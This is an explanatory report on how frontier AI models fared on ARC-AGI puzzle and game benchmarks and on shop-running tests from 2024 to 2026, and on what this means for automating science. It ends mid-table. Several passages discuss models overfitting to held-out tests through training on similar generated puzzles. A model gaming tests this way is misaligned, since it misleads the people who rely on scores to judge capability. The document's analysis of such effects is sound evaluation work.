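# Frontier AI failures on novel environments and everyday tasks, 2024 to 2026, and what they imply for automated science

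## What the tests measure and why they matter for automated science

Between 2024 and 2026 the leading AI models failed a series of tests that ordinary people pass fairly easily. Some of these tests are puzzles made of colored grids, or video games that nobody has seen before. Others are everyday tasks, such as filling in a form on a website, finishing paid office work or keeping a shop in stock. Over the same years the models became excellent at examinations, programming and mathematics. By the end of 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had helped Levent Alpöge find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Rubinstein records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It had also settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a proof that passed three software checkers in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*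 (2026). Yet models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lost money on all fifteen small businesses they ran for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

The contrast is most relevant to automated science, in which AI systems do most research with little human help. The failures may matter little if research is mainly like proving theorems, but they may limit how far it can be automated if it is more like running a shop, with vague goals, slow feedback and a great deal to keep track of.

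### Models, agents and harnesses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. By itself, it only takes in text or images and returns a reply. To play a game or run a shop, it has to work as an agent, acting in steps and receiving the result of each action before choosing the next.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 show the loop in its simplest form. The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to track progress toward general intelligence. The agent receives a picture of the board, a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and must answer with one action (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Suppose it answers "left" and a blue square moves one cell to the left. The agent receives the new picture, which gives it some evidence about what the left key does,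 and then chooses another action.

The harness is the software between the model and the game. It feeds the model its observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Memory needs managing because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text or other input it can take into account at one time, and a long job exceeds that limit. Andon Labs also put a model in charge of a café in Stockholm, where it kept buying supplies the café did not need. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that one of the company's staff blamed the limited context window, because the agent had no record of an old order once it had dropped out of the window. One remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue.

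These choices can matter as much as the model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for GPT-6 Astra at one reasoning-effort setting under two harnesses. The model scored 54.8% with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns and used compaction. A published score therefore measures the model and harness together, although headlines usually credit only the model.

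### Memorization and held-out tests

A test score is evidence of ability only if the answers were new to whoever took the test. Models learn from so much text that this is hard to guarantee. Memorization is when a model reproduces something from its training instead of working it out, and contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in the training data. Both are serious problems when video games are used as tests. Greg Kamradt, who leads ARC Prize, said at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair that the training data already contained a lot of Pokémon material, so it is impossible to tell from a model's progress through the game what it learned while playing and what it recalled.

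Test makers usually use a held-out test, whose items they keep private so that models cannot have trained on them. The ARC Prize Foundation showed why this is necessary when it released a program that scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying recorded human moves. The official scores come from private games, which the Foundation divides into two sets. Testing a commercial model requires sending the games to the company's servers, which carries a small risk of a leak, so the Foundation keeps a separate, more tightly guarded set for its prize competition.

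Keeping test items private no longer ensures that they are unfamiliar to a model. If the private items closely resemble the public ones, a developer (or a model working for a developer) can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the reasoning that worked. A model trained this way is well prepared for the private test without having seen any of its items. *ARC-AGI-3* states the Foundation's belief that this happened, deliberately or not, to its two earlier tests. Its evidence is a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The earlier tests represent colors as numbers, and the Foundation's prompt neither named the test nor explained the code, but the model correctly took 3 to be green and 6 to be magenta. This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much of its score came from training on similar puzzles.

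*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the previous year's competition, draws the broader conclusion that the reasoning of frontier models is still tied to how well their knowledge covers a subject. If that is right, contamination is a matter of degree, because a test item can be new to a model even though its training covered the subject heavily.

Tests also become less useful when they saturate, meaning that top scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates the best systems. *PotARCin* (2026) describes the first of the ARC-AGI tests as nearly saturated. High scores on such a test may mean that models have acquired the ability it was designed to measure, or only that they have learned to do well on the test. *PotARCin* therefore returns to the old puzzles to examine whether a model that produces the right answer can also use the rule behind it in closely related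 tasks.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same test, with a stated method for choosing and scoring them. The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore means that, for each game, some untrained people can finish it, not that a typical player would score 100%.

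### Skill and the acquisition of skill

Most of these tests follow, directly or in spirit, from an argument in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet distinguished skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and argued that only this efficiency should be called intelligence. Skill is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can produce it by building their own knowledge of the task into the program, as the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or by giving the system practically unlimited practice. Chollet's example of such practice is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

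Chollet argues that people easily misjudge a machine's intelligence from its skill because the same inference is sound for humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that would help with many other things. A machine may have acquired the same skill in a way that doesn't help it do anything else. On Chollet's view, we could expect a person who settled the Riemann hypothesis to be able to learn shopkeeping, but we couldn't assume the same of a model.

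Under the formal definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Priors are what the system knows about a task beforehand, and experience is what it picks up from practice. Generalization difficulty is high when the simplest program that does well during practice fails in later situations. Roughly, each task contributes the skill reached, multiplied by the generalization difficulty and divided by the sum of priors and experience, and the measure averages this over the tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and end up equally skilled, the one that needed less practice is more intelligent. If a system improves only because its makers gave it more examples, both the skill in the numerator and the experience in the denominator rise.

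Chollet also considers what the developers have seen. He uses "developer-aware generalization" to mean the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. This matters for testing because developers may have prepared the system for situations it has never met. This is why the ARC Prize Foundation leaves specially built harnesses off its official leaderboard. It does not want to measure the ingenuity of the people who built them.

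ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* uses the definition to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper adds that an AGI can learn every skill people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. ARC Prize contrasts this with a popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. It calls that a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers could in principle add the skills one job at a time.

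ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which compares the number of actions a player needs to solve an environment with the number humans need. An agent that tries every key in every position may eventually win, but its score will be close to zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the score reflects how much experience a model needs but not how much computation it uses to reason between moves.

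One objection is that puzzles are a narrow basis for a claim about everything a human can learn. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, warns that tests of this family may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. ARC Prize concedes part of this. It declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI after the 99.9% result, and noted that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the real world. In these puzzles, "acquisition" also means only working out a rule from a few examples within one task, as *PotARCin* explains. Learning a job over several months is different, and testing it well would require a shop or an office, or a good simulation of one.

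### The generality gap and the two paths

Chollet quotes a 1958 remark by the researcher Friedberg about machines that might "solve mathematical problems with imagination, practice a profession or direct an organization". Friedberg saw two ways to get such machines. People could either reduce the activity to a science so exact that they can tell a machine how to do it, or build a machine that does not need precise instructions. Friedberg could treat mathematics, the professions and management as one problem, but by 2026 models were better at some of these than others. This unevenness reflects the generality gap, the difference between what a model can do in its strong domains and the range of things an ordinary person can learn to do.

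According to *ARC-AGI-3*, current models can automate a field if their knowledge covers it well enough and the field supplies exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. The strong domains meet both conditions. Tasks with such feedback are called verifiable, meaning that someone can check the result quickly and reliably, as with a formal proof or a program with tests. The Riemann proof runs to 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean, far more than anyone could read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it one day after its release. There is no comparable way to check whether a café has ordered the right amount of bread. The owner needs some weeks to find out, and even then the result may be due to the weather.

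It is unclear how much of science resembles the Riemann proof and how much resembles everyday tasks like the bread example. AI might automate most research before it matches people across ordinary tasks (the science-first path), or it might need to match them before it can automate most research (the generality-first path). ARC Prize leans toward the second view, and calls the ability to acquire skills and reason generally a prerequisite for an intelligence that can accelerate innovation. But in an April 2026 paper, seven months before the Riemann proof, the Foundation also wrote that many scientific fields, including drug discovery, are highly automatable because they are mechanistic, and that efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" remains well out of reach. The two statements are compatible if most research does not shift paradigms, so part of the disagreement is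 about what "most research" includes.

How useful the everyday tests are to forecasters depends on whether AI becomes generally competent before or after it can automate science. If generality comes first, the tests give early warning. As long as agents cannot run a café, automated research is some way off, and a jump in the café's profits would suggest that it was getting closer. If science comes first, a forecaster who waited for the café to succeed would be watching the wrong indicator. AI research is itself a science, with many tasks that a computer can check, so it could be among the first sciences to be automated, and the automated researchers might then give AI the general competence it still lacked. Ordinary offices might notice little until late if science comes first, but if generality does, they would change before laboratories or at the same time.

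### Three readings of the failures

The failures may have nothing to do with research ability. An agent that buys too many rubber gloves may still find proofs and drug candidates, just as a brilliant chemist may be bad at bookkeeping. If so, research output should keep rising even if agents continue to lose money running shops.

Or the failures may show that models lack abilities that research also needs. Scientists often begin without a clear goal and find out by trial which variables matter. They may wait months for an ambiguous result, and they have to remember why they wanted it. An agent that loses track of its orders might lose track of its experiments too. If so, the same weaknesses should appear in research once projects get long and results take longer to check, and models that improve on these tests should also improve at research.

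The tests may also have been poorly set up, with a clumsy interface or a harness that discarded what the model had worked out. Such failures should disappear quickly with a better harness or the next model. The two GPT-6 Astra scores show how large the effect can be, but a harness can also carry human know-how into the test. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when researchers built harnesses with three of the benchmark's public games in mind and then tried them on the full public set, performance improved hugely on one game and not at all on another. A better score with a new harness is good evidence that the original set-up was at fault only if the gain carries over to tasks the harness builders had not seen.

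The same model can fail a puzzle game test and a café test for different reasons. The interpretation of each test also depends largely on whether scores rose because of better general ability, a different harness, or just more practice on similar tasks.

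## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles built to resist memorization

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019, alongside the paper that defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only ideas that children acquire very early, such as that objects persist, that they can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical. The best models failed at these puzzles for about five years, but by November 2026 they solved more than 90% of ARC-AGI-2.

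### How a puzzle works

A typical puzzle has two to five example pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. The solver receives a new input grid and has two attempts to produce the output grid with every cell correct.

*PotARCin* describes a very small puzzle from ARC-AGI-1. Its grids are three cells wide and three cells high, and each row of the input contains one gray cell. In the output, each row has a single solid color. Two examples and a test might look like this:

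| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, input | gray on the right | gray in the middle | gray on the left |
| Example 1, output | green | yellow | red |
| Example 2, input | gray on the right | gray on the right | gray on the right |
| Example 2, output | green | green | green |
| Test input | gray on the right | gray on the left | gray in the middle |

Each row turns green if its gray cell is on the right, yellow if it is in the middle and red if it is on the left. From the first example alone, a solver might guess that the top row always turns green, the middle row yellow and the bottom row red. The second example rules this out, because all three of its rows have a gray cell on the right and all three turn green. By the gray-cell rule, the answer to the test is green, red, yellow, from top to bottom.

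Other rules fit the examples too. For example, one research project wrote a program that generates new versions of this puzzle on wider grids, where the color depends on which third of the row contains the odd cell. A solver who had seen only three-by-three grids would have little reason to think of that rule. The answer counted as correct is the one the puzzle's author had in mind, so a solver also needs a sense of which rules people find natural.

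### Why base models failed and reasoning models did not

The program that won the first competition, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of ready-made grid operations, without a language model. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that it solved 20% of the private puzzles. Over the next few years, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000. Yet the best scores were still only around 34% in early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025).

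*ARC-AGI-3* argues that a base language model, one that answers without working anything out first, can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training. This usually works well because most text closely resembles earlier text, but it works badly on a puzzle whose rule appears nowhere else.

A reasoning model writes many intermediate steps before it answers. It can propose a rule, check it against the examples, and try another if one of them doesn't fit. Researchers call this test-time reasoning because the extra computation happens while the model is working on the problem, not during training.

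In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set, at an estimated cost of $200 per puzzle. With far more computation it reached 88%, at about $20,000 per puzzle. The weaker version of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public scored 53% at its medium setting.

However, o3 had reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. This was within the rules, since the public training puzzles exist to teach the format, but the score therefore reflects practice as well as reasoning. I doubt that practice explains most of the score.

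The same puzzles had been public since 2019, so earlier base models had probably seen them too. Base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

### Making the puzzles harder

By then the first set had several known weaknesses. The organizers found that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force. They had also used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and given out an estimated 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that most of the puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning.

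ARC-AGI-2 has larger grids, more objects and, most importantly, rules that interact. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the colored shapes and fit each into the matching hole. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each position depends on the one before, so the solver can't skip any steps. In a third, the solver stacks shapes on the left or right depending on a cue such as the color of their outline. Some puzzles contain a key in which small rectangles with one, two or three holes show which color to give larger shapes with the same number of holes.

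Chollet's team tested the candidate puzzles on 407 people in a conference room, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each puzzle they solved. The team kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 rests on this rule. Typical individuals did much worse, succeeding on only 66% of their attempts at the test grids. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average on the semi-private set at 53% or lower, because about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. That average may understate what people can do, since participants could earn more by skipping hard puzzles than by persisting with them.

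In May 2025, o3 at its medium setting scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and the winning system from the 2024 competition fell from 56% to 2.5%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. People took longer on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, averaging 2.7 minutes per puzzle, but could still solve it. A system's scores could drop this way because it had only memorized the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or because it could reason about one rule but not several at once.

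### The methods that raised the scores

Every puzzle comes with a few solved examples, so a system can practice on them and test its ideas before it answers. All the successful methods make use of this.

In test-time training, the system uses a puzzle's examples to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, before answering. It might hide the output of one example and train the model to predict it from the others. Rotating the grids or swapping their colors creates more training examples. A team called MindsAI pioneered the method on ARC puzzles in 2023 and raised its score on the private ARC-AGI-1 set from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. It did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5% with the same technique. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) reports 47.5% on the semi-private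 set, a decline that may have occurred because those puzzles differ more from the ones used in development.

Some researchers did without pretrained models. CompressARC, one of the prize-winning papers of 2025, trains a randomly initialized network of 76,000 weights on each puzzle separately for about 20 minutes, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million weights, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half. These networks were small and were not trained on internet text, so a good part of ARC-AGI-1 evidently requires neither wide knowledge nor a large model.

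Another approach is to write a small program for each puzzle. For the gray-cell puzzle, the program would find the gray cell in each row, look up the color for its position and fill the row. The system runs candidate programs on the examples and discards any that give a wrong output. Ryan Greenblatt used a language model to write the candidates and reached 42% on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program that uses no neural networks. It looks for short rules that account for the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each.

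A refinement loop goes further by learning from failed candidates. The system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples, uses the errors to revise it and repeats. Among the 2025 entrants, Jeremy Berman evolved solutions written as plain-language instructions, and Eric Pang evolved Python programs. The company Poetiq built a loop around commercial models. The model writes code for a puzzle, the system runs it, checks it and fixes the errors, and several independent runs contribute to the final answer (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*). ARC Prize (2025) verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle.

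Reasoning models do something similar in the text they generate as they reason. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned for 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the more intensive Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. ARC Prize expected the companies to build general forms of refinement into their commercial systems.

### Competition entries and commercial models

ARC Prize tests competition entries and commercial models on ARC-AGI-2 under different conditions. Competition entries run without internet access on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. In 2025, each entry had twelve hours on four modest Nvidia L4 chips to solve 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle, and the final ranking used only the 120 puzzles in the private set. Commercial models run on their companies' own servers, so ARC Prize tests them on the semi-private set.

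| | Best competition entry (private set) | A leading commercial model without an added loop (semi-private set) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 24.03% | 52.9% (GPT-5.2, December) |
| 2026 | 91.25% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November) |

NVARC, a team from Nvidia, won the 2025 competition. It combined test-time training with large numbers of artificial puzzles and spent about 20 cents per task. A year later Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%, which no team had reached in the previous two competitions.

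*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, built on an openly available Chinese language model with 176 billion weights that was heavily compressed to fit the competition's hardware. Several agents write and test programs in separate workspaces, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four L4 chips and twelve hours, the same limits as in 2025, so the gain must come from better models and methods. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than a single breakthrough, which fits ARC Prize's judgment in late 2025 that engineering had become the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

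Among commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, at $1.90 per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. The same page shows that ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates them, since ten entries from three companies scored exactly 98.5%. The identical scores may mean that the last puzzle or two are ambiguous or faulty.

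### Did the models overfit?

ARC Prize uses the term "knowledge-dependent overfitting" for the suspected effect of training on many similar puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* states that nobody can say how much this effect raised the scores. NVARC is known to have used the method, since it openly trained on artificial puzzles.

The competition results are good evidence against the simpler suspicion that the answers had leaked. Chen's system ran offline on puzzles that the organizers had never sent to a company's servers. If an open system can reach 91% on those puzzles, a commercial model could reach 95% on the semi-private set without leaked answers.

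The hidden sets cannot establish whether models have overfit. Chollet's team matched the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. This makes the scores comparable, but practice on puzzles like the public ones is therefore likely to help on the hidden ones. A better test would use puzzles from a different source.

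*PotARCin* provides 50 of these, made by hand at the Santa Fe Institute. Its researchers gave five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both the new puzzles and 400 old public ones. Besides producing the output grid, each model had to use the rule in five other ways:

- write it as a program
- tell valid examples from invalid ones
- invent a new example
- repair a broken one
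- work backward from an output to a possible input

The models passed all five tasks 21% to 58% of the time on the old puzzles, but only 1% to 8% of the time on the new ones. Their ordinary output scores also fell. Both drops would be expected if the models had overfit to the old puzzles, but the new puzzles were probably harder, most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, and the researchers did not measure how well people do on the five tasks.

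Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested openly available models on 1,600 new puzzles from a generator program, with ten test grids for each puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Someone who understood a puzzle's rule would usually get all ten. However, the models' internal representations grouped puzzles by the operation involved, such as recoloring or moving an object, even when the puzzles looked quite different, which pure memorization would not easily explain. The study did not include the closed frontier models, so it provides little evidence about GPT-6.2.

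The forum post on human baselines suggested that some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles had several legitimate answers and predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, but GPT-6.2 did score above 95%. The puzzles may be clearer than the post suggested, or the model may have learned which answers ARC's designers tend to prefer, which would be a mild form of overfitting.

Overfitting probably helped, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because base models did badly even with access to the same public puzzles. The episode also fits ARC Prize's account of what current AI can automate. Developers could supply the missing knowledge by generating more puzzles, and the examples gave the models a quick way to check their work. The same methods may work for research with those two features, which favors the science-first path for at least part of science. But the puzzles are a poor guide to work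 in which nobody supplies the examples. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules by acting.

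## ARC-AGI-3, puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released on March 25, 2026, is a set of 135 small video games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The best model at launch scored 0.37%. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%. Part of the rise came from better models and part from software that let them keep their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize and OpenAI argued about whether scores with or without that software were the fair ones.

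### Finding the rules by playing

A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to submit a move. Each game offers at most five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell of the board. The keys have names like ACTION3, which don't indicate what they do. The board changes only when the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter.

The game code-named cd82 has a container of paint and, in the top-left corner, a pattern. By trying the keys one at a time, a player can find that ACTION3 rotates the container and ACTION5 dips it or pours the paint. The player then has to guess that the pattern is a target and work out how to reproduce it with the two keys. The container's direction determines which side gets the paint, so the player needs to turn it to suit the pattern before dipping it. Of the eleven people who tried cd82, eight finished all six levels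 and two never got past the second. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that getting started is the hard part, since most people who understood the early levels went on to finish the game.

The first level of every game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with something new. In ar25, for example, the first level depends on mirrored movement, and in the second the player can also move the mirror's axis.

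The designers could not use letters, digits, pictures of real objects such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solvers combined. To rule out lucky wins, the designers ran up to a million random moves on each game and required every level after the tutorial to remain unbeaten.

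The private games are harder than the 25 public ones and use mostly different mechanics, a response to suspected overfitting on the grid puzzles.

### How the scoring works

For each level an agent completes, ARC Prize compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the level score is 25%. The testers normally stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a person, so the lowest possible score for a completed level is about 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

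The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the second level counts twice as much as the first. In the seven-level game ka59, the weights add up to 28. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, got no further, and scored 2.04% for the game, which implies a human baseline of about 28 actions for that level. Even a perfect first level would have earned it only 1/28, or 3.6%. The final result is the average over all the games. An agent that played the first three levels of every six-level game as efficiently as people do, and then got stuck, would score only 29% on those games.

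The human baseline has changed since launch. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* uses the second-best player on each level, but the Foundation switched to the median player on April 14 (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). The April 20 version of the paper still uses the second-best player in the formula but the upper median in a later passage. The September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra uses the median number of actions among players who completed the level.

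The difference can be large on a single level. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions, and an agent takes 20. Under the old rule the baseline is 12 and the agent scores 36%, while under the new rule the baseline is 20 and it scores 100%. ARC Prize made the change because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the minimum number of actions impossible to achieve. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels can offset weak play on another. ARC Prize says the two changes together shifted scores by only half a percentage point.

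### How well people do

The launch paper reports tests on 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a San Francisco testing center. They could play each game only once, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. In a forum discussion, Chollet wrote that many testers were unemployed or underemployed, and contrasted them with the PhD-level experts that other AI benchmarks use as a baseline.

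*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, whereas the AI figure is a model's average score. Across the public games in ARC Prize's results table, people solved every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set, which is easier than the private set.

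*momom2's Shortform* called the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. It objects that the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, that squaring penalizes anything below the baseline, and that the cap hides anything above it. This is a fair criticism of the headline, but there was still a gap in March, because an average of something like 48% is far above 0.37%.

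### Three ways of failing

After launch, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the public games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models from the spring of 2026 that had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three types of failure.

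The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus found by its fourth move that ACTION3 rotated the container, and by its sixth that ACTION5 applied the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong or Breakout, and then spent their moves testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5, for example, treated ls20, which is about combinations of keys, as a version of Breakout.

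The models also sometimes won a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it won anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking the targets to fill them.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle early on a theory and act on it confidently, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 mentioned the right idea more often than Opus did, but was less likely to stick with it. In the game ar25, it described the mirror effect correctly, then reinterpreted the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi in turn.

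There are two reasons to be cautious about this diagnosis. First, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning under the normal test, so ARC Prize used a separate mode that prompted the model to explain itself. Second, the software for the normal test discarded each model's private reasoning after every move. At least some of the apparent inability to commit may have come from this loss, since a model without its earlier reasons for favoring the mirror theory might well go back to considering Tetris.

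*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded players thinking aloud as they worked through the games, and found that people also rely on analogies with familiar things. These analogies let both people and models guess some mechanics before triggering them. The models' mistake was therefore probably holding on to a bad analogy for too long, rather than using one at all.

### From under 1% to 100%

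The table shows some of the leading scores on the semi-private games. The September entry gives the best result under each of the two harnesses.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| About June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
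| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The test conditions changed over time. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the testers reworded the prompt around the time of the Opus 4.8 test to explicitly invite models to write notes for later turns. That run also exceeded the Foundation's cost limit at the time, $10,000, so the Foundation set a maximum cost per game.

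ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had finished before. ARC Prize had time to test it only at its "high" reasoning setting, so 30.16% may not be the best score it could have achieved. ARC Prize's list includes Claude Fable 5 in June but gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize had declined to run its verified tests on that model because Anthropic's data-retention terms would have exposed the private items.

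### The dispute over memory

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzling, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In an explanation published on July 29, the company argued that two features of ARC Prize's official harness had hidden what the model could do.

The first concerned the private reasoning that OpenAI's models write before they reply. The harness deleted this reasoning after each move and kept only the visible reply. The model could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

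The second was how the harness handled long games. It dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the limit leaves room for about 42 boards. Some levels take people 50 moves, so an agent could no longer have the start of a level in its conversation by the time it neared the end.

OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the private reasoning between moves and replacing truncation with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about one sixth as many output tokens. The company said it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its own products.

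Chollet largely accepted the argument about settings. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he says that general settings are fair if they are open to every customer and were not developed for the test. Using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he found this acceptable as long as the settings and costs are reported. The headline's claim is weaker than the argument about settings, because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the easier public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% is ARC Prize's own verified result.

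In September ARC Prize began to report two kinds of score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines them by what they carry forward:

- The Standard harness keeps the notes that the model chooses to write, throughout the game. It does not keep hidden reasoning.
- The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

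The ARC Prize Foundation uses the Standard harness because giving every company's model the same minimal interface makes comparison simple, and because the Foundation believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

For GPT-6 Astra the choice made an enormous difference at every level of reasoning effort:

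| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
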